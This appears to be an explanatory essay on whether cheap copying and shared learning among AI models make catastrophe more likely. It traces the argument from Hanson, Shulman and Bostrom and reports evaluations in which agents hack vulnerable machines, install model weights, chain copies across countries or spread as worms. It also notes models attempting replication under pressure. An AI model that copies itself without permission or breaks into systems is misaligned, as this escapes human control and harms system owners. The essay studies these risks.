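# Copying and shared learning in AI systems, and the argument that they make catastrophe more likely

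## The argument, where it came from and the ideas it needs

An artificial intelligence (AI) model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers and a program that does arithmetic on them. Anyone with the file can copy it in minutes and run as many instances of the model as their computers can handle. Nobody can copy a trained person this way, and several writers on catastrophic risk base an argument on this difference. They reason that once AI systems can do most of what skilled people do, the supply of skilled workers will depend on the supply of computer chips. Each new AI worker would start fully trained and, in some circumstances, would also receive what the others had learned since their training. They conclude that such a workforce could overpower human institutions, replace the people in them, or throw them into disorder.

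A hospital that needs 1,000 more surgeons can hire them from other hospitals, but then those hospitals run short and the country has as many surgeons as before. To get more, someone has to raise and train them. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, estimates that a person takes close to two or even three decades from birth to become productive, depending on the work. Surgery is at the slow end of that range. Each surgeon then learns from her own patients, and her colleagues can learn from that experience only what she can describe or demonstrate.

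A software firm can more easily get 1,000 more copies of its coding agent, an AI model that writes and repairs programs. It loads the same file on to more machines, or pays a supplier to do so, and the thousandth copy programs as well as the first. Such agents can program very well. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent feats of AI the translation of Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The firm still needs chips, electricity and work that can be divided among a thousand programmers. The comparison with surgeons is also slightly unfair, because surgeons work with their hands, and a thousand copies of a surgical model would need a thousand robots.

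### What a copy is, and where its learning sits

Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The numbers in the model's file, up to trillions of them, are its weights, and they determine how probable each possible next token is after a given stretch of text. Training sets the weights. The training program gives the model text to continue, or tasks the program can score, and measures how far the output falls short. It then calculates the direction and size of the change to each weight that would have reduced the error (the gradient), and moves the weights a little that way. It repeats this on thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. The model computes a token, adds it to the text, and then computes the next one, normally without any change to its weights.

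An agent is a model set up to carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. It runs in the same loop, except that some of its output is commands, and the results come back as more input text. A copy's context is all the text it has as input at a given moment, including its instructions, the files it has opened and its own notes.

A running copy stores information in two places. Its weights are identical to those of every other copy and stay fixed. Its context is its own, and is lost when the copy stops unless someone saves it. If one copy of the coding agent discovers, after an hour of failed attempts, that the firm's payment system rejects dates in a certain format, that discovery is only in its context, and the next copy starts without it. The firm can save a note and add it to the other copies' contexts, which is quick but takes up space there. It can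 also train the model further on the record of what happened and distribute the new weights, which is slower. A surgeon's brain holds new information and learns from it continuously, but only for that surgeon.

The remaining term is compute, meaning computing capacity, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in numbers of a standard chip. It helps to distinguish a "file" from a "copy" because a weights file on a disk needs almost no compute, while a running copy needs a good deal for as long as it runs. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, the machines that trained a model can afterwards run many instances of it in parallel. A developer who has just finished training therefore already owns the hardware for a large workforce of copies.

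### The argument in seven premises

Taken apart, the argument looks like this:

1. Whoever holds a trained model can duplicate it cheaply.
2. Enough compute exists to run very many copies at once.
3. What one copy learns, all the others can acquire.
4. The copies can work together.
5. Their number can grow, with their own work helping to pay for, design or seize more compute.
6. They may act alike, against human interests or in the service of a few people.
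7. A workforce of this kind could cause a catastrophe.

Only the first is purely a fact about software. The second is true of present models but is a forecast about later ones. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years of that growth would multiply it by ten billion, so for every copy running today, there could be more copies than there are people. They add that more advanced models might each need much more compute, which would reduce the number of copies.

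The third and fourth premises are only partly established. For the third, computers can certainly exchange records and weight changes, but whether this spreads skill as widely as stated is a question about learning that experiments can answer. For the fourth, copies of a model already work in teams, but any claim about how much a very large team would get done is a forecast.

The last three premises are all forecasts. The essay *Digital Minds* quotes a 2022 paper by Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who think that once a few digital minds exist, they could multiply exponentially or even faster, "until limited by other constraints". How much they multiply would depend heavily on those constraints. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts a related question about computer systems capable of subjective experience. They asked how fast these systems'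 total capacity for welfare would grow, which is different from how much work the systems could do. The median answer was that this capacity could match that of a billion humans within five years of the first such system.

The respondents' reasons apply better here than their number does. They cited the ease of replication and the compute left over from training as reasons to expect fast growth. Their reasons to doubt it were shortages of chips, energy and capital, weak demand, and possible government bans. One respondent reported "huge error bars", and Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably leans towards people who find digital minds likely or important.

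*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives a simple argument for the sixth premise, that instances of one superintelligent system may naturally collude if they are built to share the same goals. Copies may not meet this condition. They share weights, but different customers may give them different instructions, and how much their goals depend on each is an open question.

The argument depends on some premises more than others. If the third is false, each copy still starts with everything that training gave it, but the workforce improves only when the developer trains a new model. If the fourth is false, a million copies could still take a great many jobs, but they would work separately and have trouble organising a campaign. The argument doesn't need the fifth if the second already supplies enough copies. If the sixth is false, the copies work for many different people who can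 check one another, and the argument for a deliberate takeover fails. The slower worry that institutions might not cope with so much cheap labour would remain.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that evidence for one step of an argument like this one does not automatically support the whole pathway, so each step needs its own argument. They also decline to multiply the factors into a single figure for risk. That seems right here, if only because the premises share causes. Cheaper chips, for example, would make both the second and the fifth more likely. The paper divides "catastrophe" into human extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Showing that a workforce of copies could badly disrupt an economy is not enough to show that it could cause any of these.

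### From uploaded lawyers to copied AI

Most of the argument is older than the technology that now makes it persuasive. Robin Hanson, then an AI researcher and later an economist, worked out much of it for a different kind of machine. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, supposed that AI would prove very hard to design, and that engineers would learn to scan a human brain and reproduce it in software, unit by unit, before they could design AI. He called the result an upload; later writers also call it a whole brain emulation. An upload is a particular person's mind on a computer, with that person's skills, wishes and fears.

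Hanson's main example is an uploaded contract lawyer. Someone offers to lend a copy of her the money for its own artificial brain and body. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough to repay the loan and still find life worth living. Most uploads might refuse, but Hanson's argument needs only a few to accept. Those few keep copying themselves until the wage for contract lawyers drops nearly to the lowest that any one of them will work for. By then, a large fraction of all contract lawyers are copies of the one upload willing to work for the least. Copies need no upbringing or professional training and are "immediately ready to become productive", so the limits on copying are economic and political. They depend on who will pay for copies and who will try to stop them.

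Hanson's argument contains the first premise and the fifth, and it explains the fifth through wages and credit. It lacks the third, because his copies diverge from the moment of copying and each learns for itself. He suspected that a large family of copies would be at a disadvantage in creative trades because its members think too much alike. He also did not foresee a catastrophe. He expected wages to fall but total wealth to rise, so that people who owned shares in the new economy could stop working and still get richer. On the risk of an armed takeover, he remarked that short people could in principle kill all the tall people tonight but don't, because the two groups live mixed together. He advised integrating uploads into society, and in a footnote he extended this advice to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

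Shulman (2010) started from the same uploads but reached a darker view, mainly because he added co-operation. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* describes an employer who saves the state of an emulated worker when she is most rested and alert. For each short job, the employer starts a fresh copy from that state and deletes it afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The scheme requires copies that accept deletion for the good of the group, and he called a group of such copies a superorganism. Present AI agents already work in roughly this way, since each new copy starts from the same weights with an empty context, and no one's consent is needed.

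Regular deletion also keeps the copies' values from drifting, which worried Shulman more. A government could staff its army, bureaucracy and police with billions of copies of one saved state. He imagines two powers whose weapons would let either destroy the other in a first strike, though retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would see that as a disaster, but a superorganism would lose only members that it replaces every day, so the threat of retaliation would no longer deter it. Shulman also saw a possible benefit in this reliability, because teams of copies with stable, tested loyalties could police a treaty between states that distrust each other.

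The paper deals only with emulated brains, but in January 2010 Shulman gave a talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, whose abstract covers intelligent software in general. In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson treats the paper as support for another argument, in which a single artificial mind improves itself very fast and ends up ruling the world. The two arguments are worth distinguishing because the argument from copying would still hold if there were a million copies, each no cleverer than a good engineer.

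By then Bostrom had made the point about AI directly. In *Superintelligence* (2009), a three-page essay that shares its title with his later book, he wrote that each new copy of an artificial intellect can start "endowed with all the knowledge accumulated by its predecessors". Sotala's 2012 paper covered both uploads and AI. Its list of co-operative advantages has copyability, perfect co-operation, better communication and the transfer of skills, so the first, third and fourth premises appear together. Sotala also warned that digital minds might collectively gain more power to achieve their goals than humanity has, and that their goals might be very different from ours. A commentary on the paper at IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, called the claim behind it the "Decisive Advantage Thesis".

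Sotala also estimated how many copies of a mind could run on a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He assumed a botnet as large as the biggest then on record, made up of personal computers a hundred times as fast as those of 2012. If a mind needs 10¹³ operations per second, such a network could run about 12,000 copies. The result depends heavily on how much computation one mind needs. The estimates he cites for AI include 10¹¹ and 10¹⁴ operations per second, which would give about 1.2 million and 1,200 copies. His range for uploads begins at 10¹⁸, which is too high for the network to run even one.

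Sotala also states what each advantage requires. Copyability requires enough hardware. Perfect co-operation and the transfer of skills require minds that their makers can understand and modify, and he says these advantages shrink to the extent that they can't. For instance, a skill can be transferred only as far as someone can separate it from the rest of the mind that has it.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the list its best-known form. AI Impacts reprints the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. It names ten advantages, five in hardware (speed and storage, for example) and five in software. Three of the software advantages belong to the argument from copying. "Duplicability" is the first premise. "Goal coordination" covers the fourth and part of the sixth. A "copy clan", meaning a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal,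 would avoid the quarrels and conflicting aims that hamper any large group of people. "Memory sharing" is the strongest form of the third premise. Bostrom writes that a billion copies of a program could synchronise their databases periodically, after which every copy would know whatever any of them had learned in the previous hour.

He added that memories can pass directly between minds only if the minds store them in a standard format, and he thought the first brain emulations would not. The third premise therefore entered the argument as a claim about AI, while the first and fifth entered as claims about uploads. Copies of one present-day model do share a standard format, in the sense that their weights correspond one to one. But such a model has no database of memories to synchronise. Its knowledge is spread across the weights, so combining what two copies have learned is harder than merging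 two lists.

The book also gave a name, collective superintelligence, to what many copies might form together. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *collective superintelligence* defines it as a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. Bostrom distinguished it from speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does but faster, and quality superintelligence, which does things that human minds in practice cannot. Collective superintelligence is best at tasks that can be divided into parts. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, illustrates this limit with a search for one fact on the internet. A person working at ten times the normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people at normal speed would find it only a little sooner than one.

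Later versions of the argument shift the emphasis. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, stresses that copies can pool what they learn, while Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put more weight on the number of AI workers.

### Six advantages of digital intelligence

Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* gives the fullest recent account of what sets digital intelligence apart. Genewein and colleagues use AGI (artificial general intelligence) for a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. They use ASI (artificial superintelligence) for one that, on virtually any task, outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. One ASI, they note, may consist of millions of instances, so it closely resembles Bostrom's collective superintelligence. They list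 six advantages of digital intelligence and expect all of them to grow with more compute. The two in bold matter most to the argument from copying.

| Advantage | What it consists in |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | AI takes in and produces information at high bandwidth; present language models can read several books in seconds |
| Internal processing speed | More compute speeds up reasoning, through faster successive steps or through more steps in parallel |
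| Working memory and memorisation | AI can hold far more in working memory than a person can, and can memorise large parts of the internet |
| Substrate independence | An AI system can move to another computer, perhaps even while it runs |
| **Lossless replication** | Operators can copy the program and its memory state, keep backups, and start, halt or resume instances as they need them |
| **High-bandwidth sharing of experience** | Operators can store, share and replay records of what instances did, for use in training; instances of the same kind can also share averaged gradients |

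Lossless replication goes further than the first premise because it covers the memory state as well as the weights. The coding firm could let one copy spend a week learning the firm's software, save that copy's context, and start the next thousand copies from there. This is the only one of the six that doesn't depend on a forecast. More compute lets people run more copies, but strictly speaking it doesn't increase the ability to copy a file.

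Genewein and colleagues state two qualifications to the sharing of experience. First, copies can pool gradients only if they are alike, because a change computed for one set of weights does not carry over to a model whose weights are arranged differently. Second, records of experience can be insufficient for learning tasks that involve decisions. A record shows what a copy did and what resulted, but it may leave out something that influenced the choice, so a model trained on it can mistake a lucky action for a good one. Apprentice surgeons have the same difficulty when they study recordings of operations, and they overcome it by operating under supervision.

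Genewein and colleagues also don't assume that a society of AI systems would be one large group of copies. One possibility they describe is a super-collective of very similar instances that share knowledge continuously and co-operate to an extreme degree. Another is a shifting market of highly diverse specialists and generalists that compete with one another. Copying would make labour cheap in both, but almost all the support for the sixth premise comes from the super-collective.

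## What it takes to copy a trained model, and whether a model can do it alone

The first premise, that whoever holds a trained model can duplicate it cheaply, rests on ordinary computer engineering. To make another copy, an operator sends the weights file from a disk to the machine that will run the copy, loads it into the memory of that machine's chips, and opens a session, which is one continuous job with its own context. Most new copies need only the last step, opening a session.

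### From a stored file to a running copy

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a trillion bytes, or 8 trillion bits. A network link that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second can move the file in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. A 400-gigabit link, of the kind that large AI data centres use, can move it in 20 seconds, while a 100-megabit household connection would need about 22 hours. Storing each weight in two bytes doubles these times.

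An operator who wants the file on many machines can have each machine that receives it pass it on, so the number of machines with a copy can double in every round. At 10 gigabits per second, ten rounds take about two and a quarter hours and bring the total to 1,024 machines.

Loading a model requires expensive hardware. A chip can compute quickly only with weights in its own memory, and Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes. The trillion-byte file therefore needs at least 13 of these chips working together to run. Smaller models need far fewer. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used two H100s to run one of the Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. Its file is about 119 gigabytes, which leaves about 41 gigabytes for software and the sessions' contexts.

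One loaded set of weights can serve many sessions at once, because inference reads the weights without changing them. To compute a token, chips spend much of the time fetching weights from memory, but they can use each weight they fetch for the next token of dozens or hundreds of sessions. The software keeps the sessions' contexts separate.

A firm that wants 1,000 more copies of its coding agent can usually send 1,000 sets of instructions to machines that already hold the weights, without transferring any model files. The new copies can start within seconds. The firm has to load the weights onto more machines only when those are full, and the supply of chips then limits the number of copies long before network speed does.

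Moving the file matters more when someone opens a new data centre or steals the model. A thief who gets the file gets everything the model learned in training, but not the chips needed to run it.

### Pausing, restoring and branching

An operator can also duplicate what a copy has picked up since training. The context is the easiest part to copy because it is text. A context of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, which take up a few megabytes and cross a 10-gigabit link in a few milliseconds. Many agents also save notes to disk and read them at the start of later sessions, and these files are just as easy to copy.

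The working state is larger. As the chips process a context, they compute intermediate results for every token and keep them in memory to avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token. The operator can save these results, which may take up many gigabytes, so that a restored copy can continue without reprocessing the text. Standard software can also save a snapshot of the computer on which the agent works, including its installed programs and half-edited files.

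With all this on disk, the operator can stop a copy mid-job and restart it a month later. The copy's context won't show the gap unless someone adds the date. Genewein and colleagues mention long space journeys as a use for this, since an AI system could stay switched off for most of the way.

Restoring the same state many times creates several branches of an agent, which can do different things. Once the coding agent has narrowed a fault down to one module, the firm can start fifty branches from that point, each trying a different repair. The firm then keeps the best repair and deletes the other branches.

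Air and colleagues used part of this technique to run their experiments. Whenever an agent had set up a model on a new machine, they saved a snapshot of that machine, and they started hundreds of later runs from these snapshots. Genewein and colleagues describe a more ambitious version, in which a developer trains one specialist on many lifetimes of simulated or recorded experience and then runs as many copies as demand requires.

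Copies started from the same saved state soon diverge, because language models normally choose each token partly at random. This is useful for trying fifty different repairs, but less useful when an operator wants fifty workers as reliable as the one she tested. A saved working state also works only with the model that produced it. After an upgrade, the new model has to process the old text from scratch, though it can still read the notes.

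Restoring an earlier state doesn't undo what a branch has done in the outside world. If the branch has emailed a customer or paid an invoice, those actions stand, and the restored copy has no record of them. Branching therefore suits work that stays inside a computer until somebody checks it, such as programming or mathematics. It suits negotiation much less, because the other party remembers every attempt.

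### The price of a copy and the price of an expert

Running a copy of a model costs money by the hour, even when the file itself is free. Air and colleagues put the price of renting two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour. Running a machine of that size day and night would cost about $44,000 to $70,000 a year. The operator can spread that cost over all the sessions the machine serves, and she stops paying when she gives it back. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and more efficient software cut the compute cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold a year. If the cost fell fourfold a year for four years, work that costs $60,000 today would cost about $230.

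Human experts take years to train, sometimes at great expense. A general surgeon in the United States typically spends four years at college, four at medical school and at least five in hospital training, so a decision to train more surgeons produces the first new ones about 13 years later. Fighter pilots are an extreme example of the expense. RAND, an American research institute, estimated in 2019 that the US Air Force spent $5.6 million training each basic qualified F-16 pilot and $10.9 million training each F-22 pilot. The Air Force has to spend that much again to train each additional pilot.

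The first copy of a model is expensive too, because it has to be trained. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training. If it runs a thousand copies, the training cost is $1 million per copy, roughly what it costs to train a highly skilled professional. If it runs a million, the cost is $1,000 per copy. The advantage over people comes from spreading the training cost over many copies, so a developer that could find work for only a few hundred would have little of that advantage.

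The difference in time doesn't depend on numbers in this way. An employer with spare chips can start a thousandth copy of a model within seconds and shut it down the same afternoon, whereas a hospital that trains too many surgeons has them for thirty years. This comparison holds only for work the model can already do. For other work, the developer must train it further, and how long that takes depends on research.

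### Tests of self-copying up to 2025

In the cases described so far, a person or company decides to run another copy. Autonomous replication means a model sets up copies of itself without a person's help or permission. The argument from copying does not depend on this, because the owners of models have commercial reasons to run as many copies as customers will pay for, and they already have the chips, the weights and the legal right to use them. Autonomous replication would reduce human control, since there could be copies that nobody had agreed to run and that nobody could switch off from one place.

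METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an early evaluation in 2023. Its researchers built four simple agents on the language models of the time and gave them twelve tasks relevant to acquiring resources, making copies of themselves and adapting to obstacles. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on the harder ones. They were unreliable at nearly every step of replication, so no single step stood out as the weak one.

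In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had crossed a "red line". They had asked agents built on two freely available models to copy themselves, and reported that one model succeeded in 50 per cent of trials and the other in 90 per cent. Critics replied that the task was easy. The agent had to copy a working set-up to another place on the same computer, which took about 30 steps of the kind of file handling and scripting that language models do well. It didn't have to obtain a machine, get the weights past any security, or spread a large model across many chips. The critics also doubted that crossing the line meant much, since a simple computer virus that carried a language model would count as self-replicating AI under the same definition. The first objection seems to me decisive against the announcement, though the experiment did show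 that quite ordinary models could do the technical core of the job.

The Fudan group then widened its test to 32 systems, with ten trials each, and 11 of the systems produced a separate running copy. Some of these had only 14 billion weights. Air and colleagues note that here too the agent had access to the target from the start.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) instead tested the steps of self-replication separately. *RepliBench*, its 2025 suite of tests, has 86 tasks in 20 families, covering obtaining resources, getting a model's weights, setting up a copy on other machines, and keeping it running there for a long time. The five leading models tested could rent machines from cloud providers and extract weights from behind simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that financial and cloud companies run on new customers, and to set up agents that would keep running.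 The best of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed more than half the tasks in 15 of the 20 families, where at least one success in ten attempts counted as a pass. This scoring is generous, because a model copying itself outside the laboratory might not get ten attempts at a bank's identity check.

Testing component tasks separately is better for ruling out self-replication than for showing that a model can do it. As UK AISI explains, a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate, but a model that can do them all may still fail to combine them. *SOCK* (2025), another set of tests, found that models had trouble of this kind, with difficulty retaining context over a long effort and making decisions as a group of agents.

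*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) compares the second Fudan study with RepliBench. It treats the Fudan study as weak evidence that models can replicate and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't, and it calls the evidence as a whole speculative. That is fair for those two studies, but the review considers no others, and several teams had already run the full sequence by the time it appeared.

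### The end-to-end tests of 2026

Air and colleagues work at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous uses of AI. They tested whether an agent on one computer could break into a second, deliberately vulnerable computer and install a working language model there. The agent received one instruction at the start and no help afterwards. They counted a run as a success if the newly installed model answered a request.

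The downloadable Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and OpenAI's GPT models couldn't, because their weights are in their developers' data centres, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model doing the copying | Runs | Took control of the target | Got the weights on to it | New copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 |
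| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 |

The Claude models had less trouble breaking in than with the later steps, at least on targets this easy. Opus 4 usually failed to transfer the weights. Six months later, Opus 4.5 transferred them in most runs but seldom got the new model to answer. Opus 4.6 completed the whole sequence in 81 per cent of its runs. The success rate for OpenAI's models rose from zero with GPT-5, released in August 2025, to 33 per cent with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. With the larger Qwen model, more runs failed when the agent handed the copying over to a second agent than at any other step. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after that step to a full context or a transfer that timed out. Both look like problems that better supporting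 software could reduce.

Counting refused runs lowers some of these success rates considerably. The larger Qwen model refused 77 of its 124 runs, so it succeeded in only 7 per cent of the total, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 15 per cent of all its runs. But the refusals were inconsistent, and they offer little protection in downloadable models, since anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

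In a further experiment, each new copy had to make the next one. The researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started the smaller Qwen model on the first. It copied itself to the second machine, that copy did the same to the third, and the third to the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened. A single copy took 30 to 60 minutes in these experiments. A 10-gigabit link would carry even the larger model's 119 gigabytes in about a minute and a half, so at that speed the transfer would be a small part of the copying time.

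The targets were much easier to attack than real systems. Each had one easy weakness and no defences, it held login details in a place where real systems rarely keep them, and the agent knew its address. Air and colleagues think the main difficulty outside the laboratory would be finding machines that have suitable chips and that an agent can reach and break into, which they didn't test. The 81 per cent for Opus 4.6 also measures how well it installs somebody else's model. To copy itself, it would first have to get its own weights out of Anthropic's data centres. Outside experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using such agents than about models acting for themselves.

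A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) tested whether a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, could spread through a whole network using a language model to decide how to proceed on each machine. The model was small enough to run on a single chip. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results. In fifteen seven-day experiments on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm gained high-level access to an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. The longest chain of copies was seven generations.

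Once the worm had broken into a machine, it nearly always copied itself, though it had ready-made tools for that step. Single attempts to break in often failed, but copies that were already running could make up for this by trying a difficult target again. A test of one agent on one target would miss this advantage of having many copies. However, the machines were vulnerable by design, and the researchers left out any attempt at concealment. Not every infected machine would need its own weights, since a machine with a suitable chip could run the model for the others.

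All these experiments measure whether a model can copy itself when someone tells it to. The evidence on whether it would do so unprompted is mixed. According to Air and colleagues, AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts, even though success on its replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. They also cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which over half the models tried to replicate when given access to a computer cluster and put under operational pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes scenarios of this sort. In one, the agent has to keep a service running as demand changes. In another, an automatic process keeps shutting down parts of the service to save resources. Adding copies may simply be a sensible way to keep the service running, so frequent replication in these scenarios is poor evidence of a drive to survive.

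Developers have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules even as success rates have risen. Anthropic used to list it among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, but dropped it from that list in 2026. OpenAI now treats it as a research subject, so it no longer holds up a model's release.

The newest experiments test whether a model could replicate without data centres. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports tests at Anthropic on cheap internet-connected devices, which often have poor security. In a simplified version of the task, GLM-5.2 (a large downloadable model) and stronger models replicated from start to finish. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer, the only ones that might fit on such devices, could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman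 expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

Even a successful replicator of this kind would run very slowly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports that the team bought 15 television boxes at about $55 each and spread a model with 26 billion weights across them. Together the boxes produced less than half a token a second, or fewer than about 1,350 words an hour. Each further copy would probably take a day or more to set up, and internet providers could notice such large files passing between devices that don't normally exchange data.

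Stanciuc compares this with Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, most of them television boxes. At 15 boxes per copy, two million devices could hold about 130,000 copies, but the devices' combined computing power would only equal that of about 40 H100s. Renting 40 H100s costs $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues quote.

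## How many copies can run at once, and how fast they work

Since most new copies need only a free place on a machine that already holds the weights, the number that can run depends on how many such machines there are. The basic formula is a division:

number of copies = available compute ÷ compute per copy

The number of copies that can run at once is the available compute divided by the compute each copy uses, both measured in operations per second. Sotala did the same calculation for his botnet. Chip sales give a fair idea of the available compute, but the compute per copy is much harder to estimate. It depends on the size of the model, how fast each copy runs and how much text a copy has to produce to finish a job, and for a model that nobody has built yet these are guesses. Published estimates range from a few thousand copies to several billion.

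### What a training run leaves behind

Many estimates assume that a developer who has finished training a model turns the same machines over to running it. Holden Karnofsky did the sum this way in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He imagined an AI system that could do more or less anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. He assumed that it would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run:

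10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

A year has about 32 million seconds, so the compute that trained this system would also be enough for about 300 million years of its work. Karnofsky describes this as several hundred million copies running for about a year each, and compares that number to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

The result is in copy-years, and the number of copies that can run at once depends on how long the training took. If the machines needed a year to do 10³⁰ operations, they could run about 300 million copies at once. If they needed only 100 days, they must be faster and could run more than a billion.

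Karnofsky adapted both inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated the compute that advanced AI would need using comparisons with the brain and other biological benchmarks. He chose values consistent with advanced AI arriving early, around 2036, and notes that the report's central values would give even more copies. Nobody has measured either input on a working system.

For language models the same calculation needs much less guesswork. Call the number of weights N and the number of tokens in the training text D. To compute one token, the chips multiply each weight by some number and add the result to a running total. That makes two operations per weight, or 2N in all. (Many models use only some of their weights for any one token, and N then counts only those.) Training does this for every token of the text and then works backwards through the model to find the gradient,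 which takes about another 4N. A whole training run therefore takes about 6ND operations, and the same compute could generate:

6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens

The size of the model doesn't affect how many copies the developer can run. A bigger model takes more compute to run, but it also took proportionally more to train, so the developer has more machines. If the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, the compute used for training could generate 45 trillion tokens of output. One copy writing 10 tokens a second would take about 143,000 years to produce that much. If the training took 100 days, the machines could run about 520,000 such copies at once.

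Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reached a similar figure for GPT-4. *Counting AGIs* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong that compares several estimates, sets out his steps. He took GPT-4's training to be 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, which implies machines that do 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. He put N at about 500 billion, so each token costs 10¹² operations. The machines could then produce 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. (The post gives the training formula as 2ND. Davidson's value for N, at his 20 training tokens per weight, follows only from 6ND.)

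Karnofsky's 300 million copy-years is about 2,200 times the figure for a language model, and the whole difference comes from the amount of training. Suppose his system were a language model that writes 10 tokens a second. To use 10¹⁴ operations a second, it would need 5 trillion weights, which is large but imaginable. For its training to take 10³⁰ operations, it would have to process about 33 quadrillion tokens, 2,200 times the 15 trillion assumed above. Karnofsky's figures therefore describe a system that needs an enormous amount of computation to train but, for its abilities, little to run.

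Text alone could not supply that much training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord for the research group Forethought, estimates that the indexed web holds some 300 trillion tokens, about 30 times the text used to train a model like GPT-4. Karnofsky's system would need a hundred times as many tokens as the web holds. But developers also train models on tasks, and the tokens a model writes in its attempts count towards D. If future training relies more on trial and error, the ratio could move closer to Karnofsky's. The smaller figure is the better guide for models trained mainly on text.

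### Speed against number

The figure of 10 tokens a second is a stand-in for human speed, which can be measured by typing, reading or thinking. *Counting AGIs* gives averages of 52 words a minute for typing and 238 for reading. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, estimates that people think in words at about 380 a minute. These rates equal 1.2, 5.3 and 8.4 tokens a second, so the choice of measure alone can change an estimate sevenfold. Large models already exceed all three. In a 2024 essay that *Counting AGIs* quotes, Dario Amodei estimated that AI systems could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20, and he put their speed at 10 to 100 times a human's.

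A copy that writes faster than a person thinks is not proportionately faster at its job, because it can use many more tokens on the same task. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on METR software tasks that take a person an hour. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 30,000 tokens in that hour. A copy writing 45 tokens a second, over five times the speed of thought, would need between 37 minutes and six hours for the same task.

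Operators can make each copy faster only by running fewer copies, because chips take time to fetch weights from memory. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates that an H100 can fetch about 3.6 trillion bytes and do 10¹⁵ operations per second, or nearly 280 operations per byte. A single session with one-byte weights uses only two operations per byte, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle over 99 per cent of the time.

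If the chip only had to fetch the model's weights, serving about 140 sessions from each fetch would keep its arithmetic units busy. But each session also has its own working state, which other sessions can't use. The chip has to hold all these states in memory and fetch them again for every new token, so it often reaches the limit of its memory capacity or bandwidth long before it reaches the limit of its arithmetic units. Reading input strains memory less than writing output, because the chip can process all the input tokens in parallel. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* models the two phases separately for this reason.

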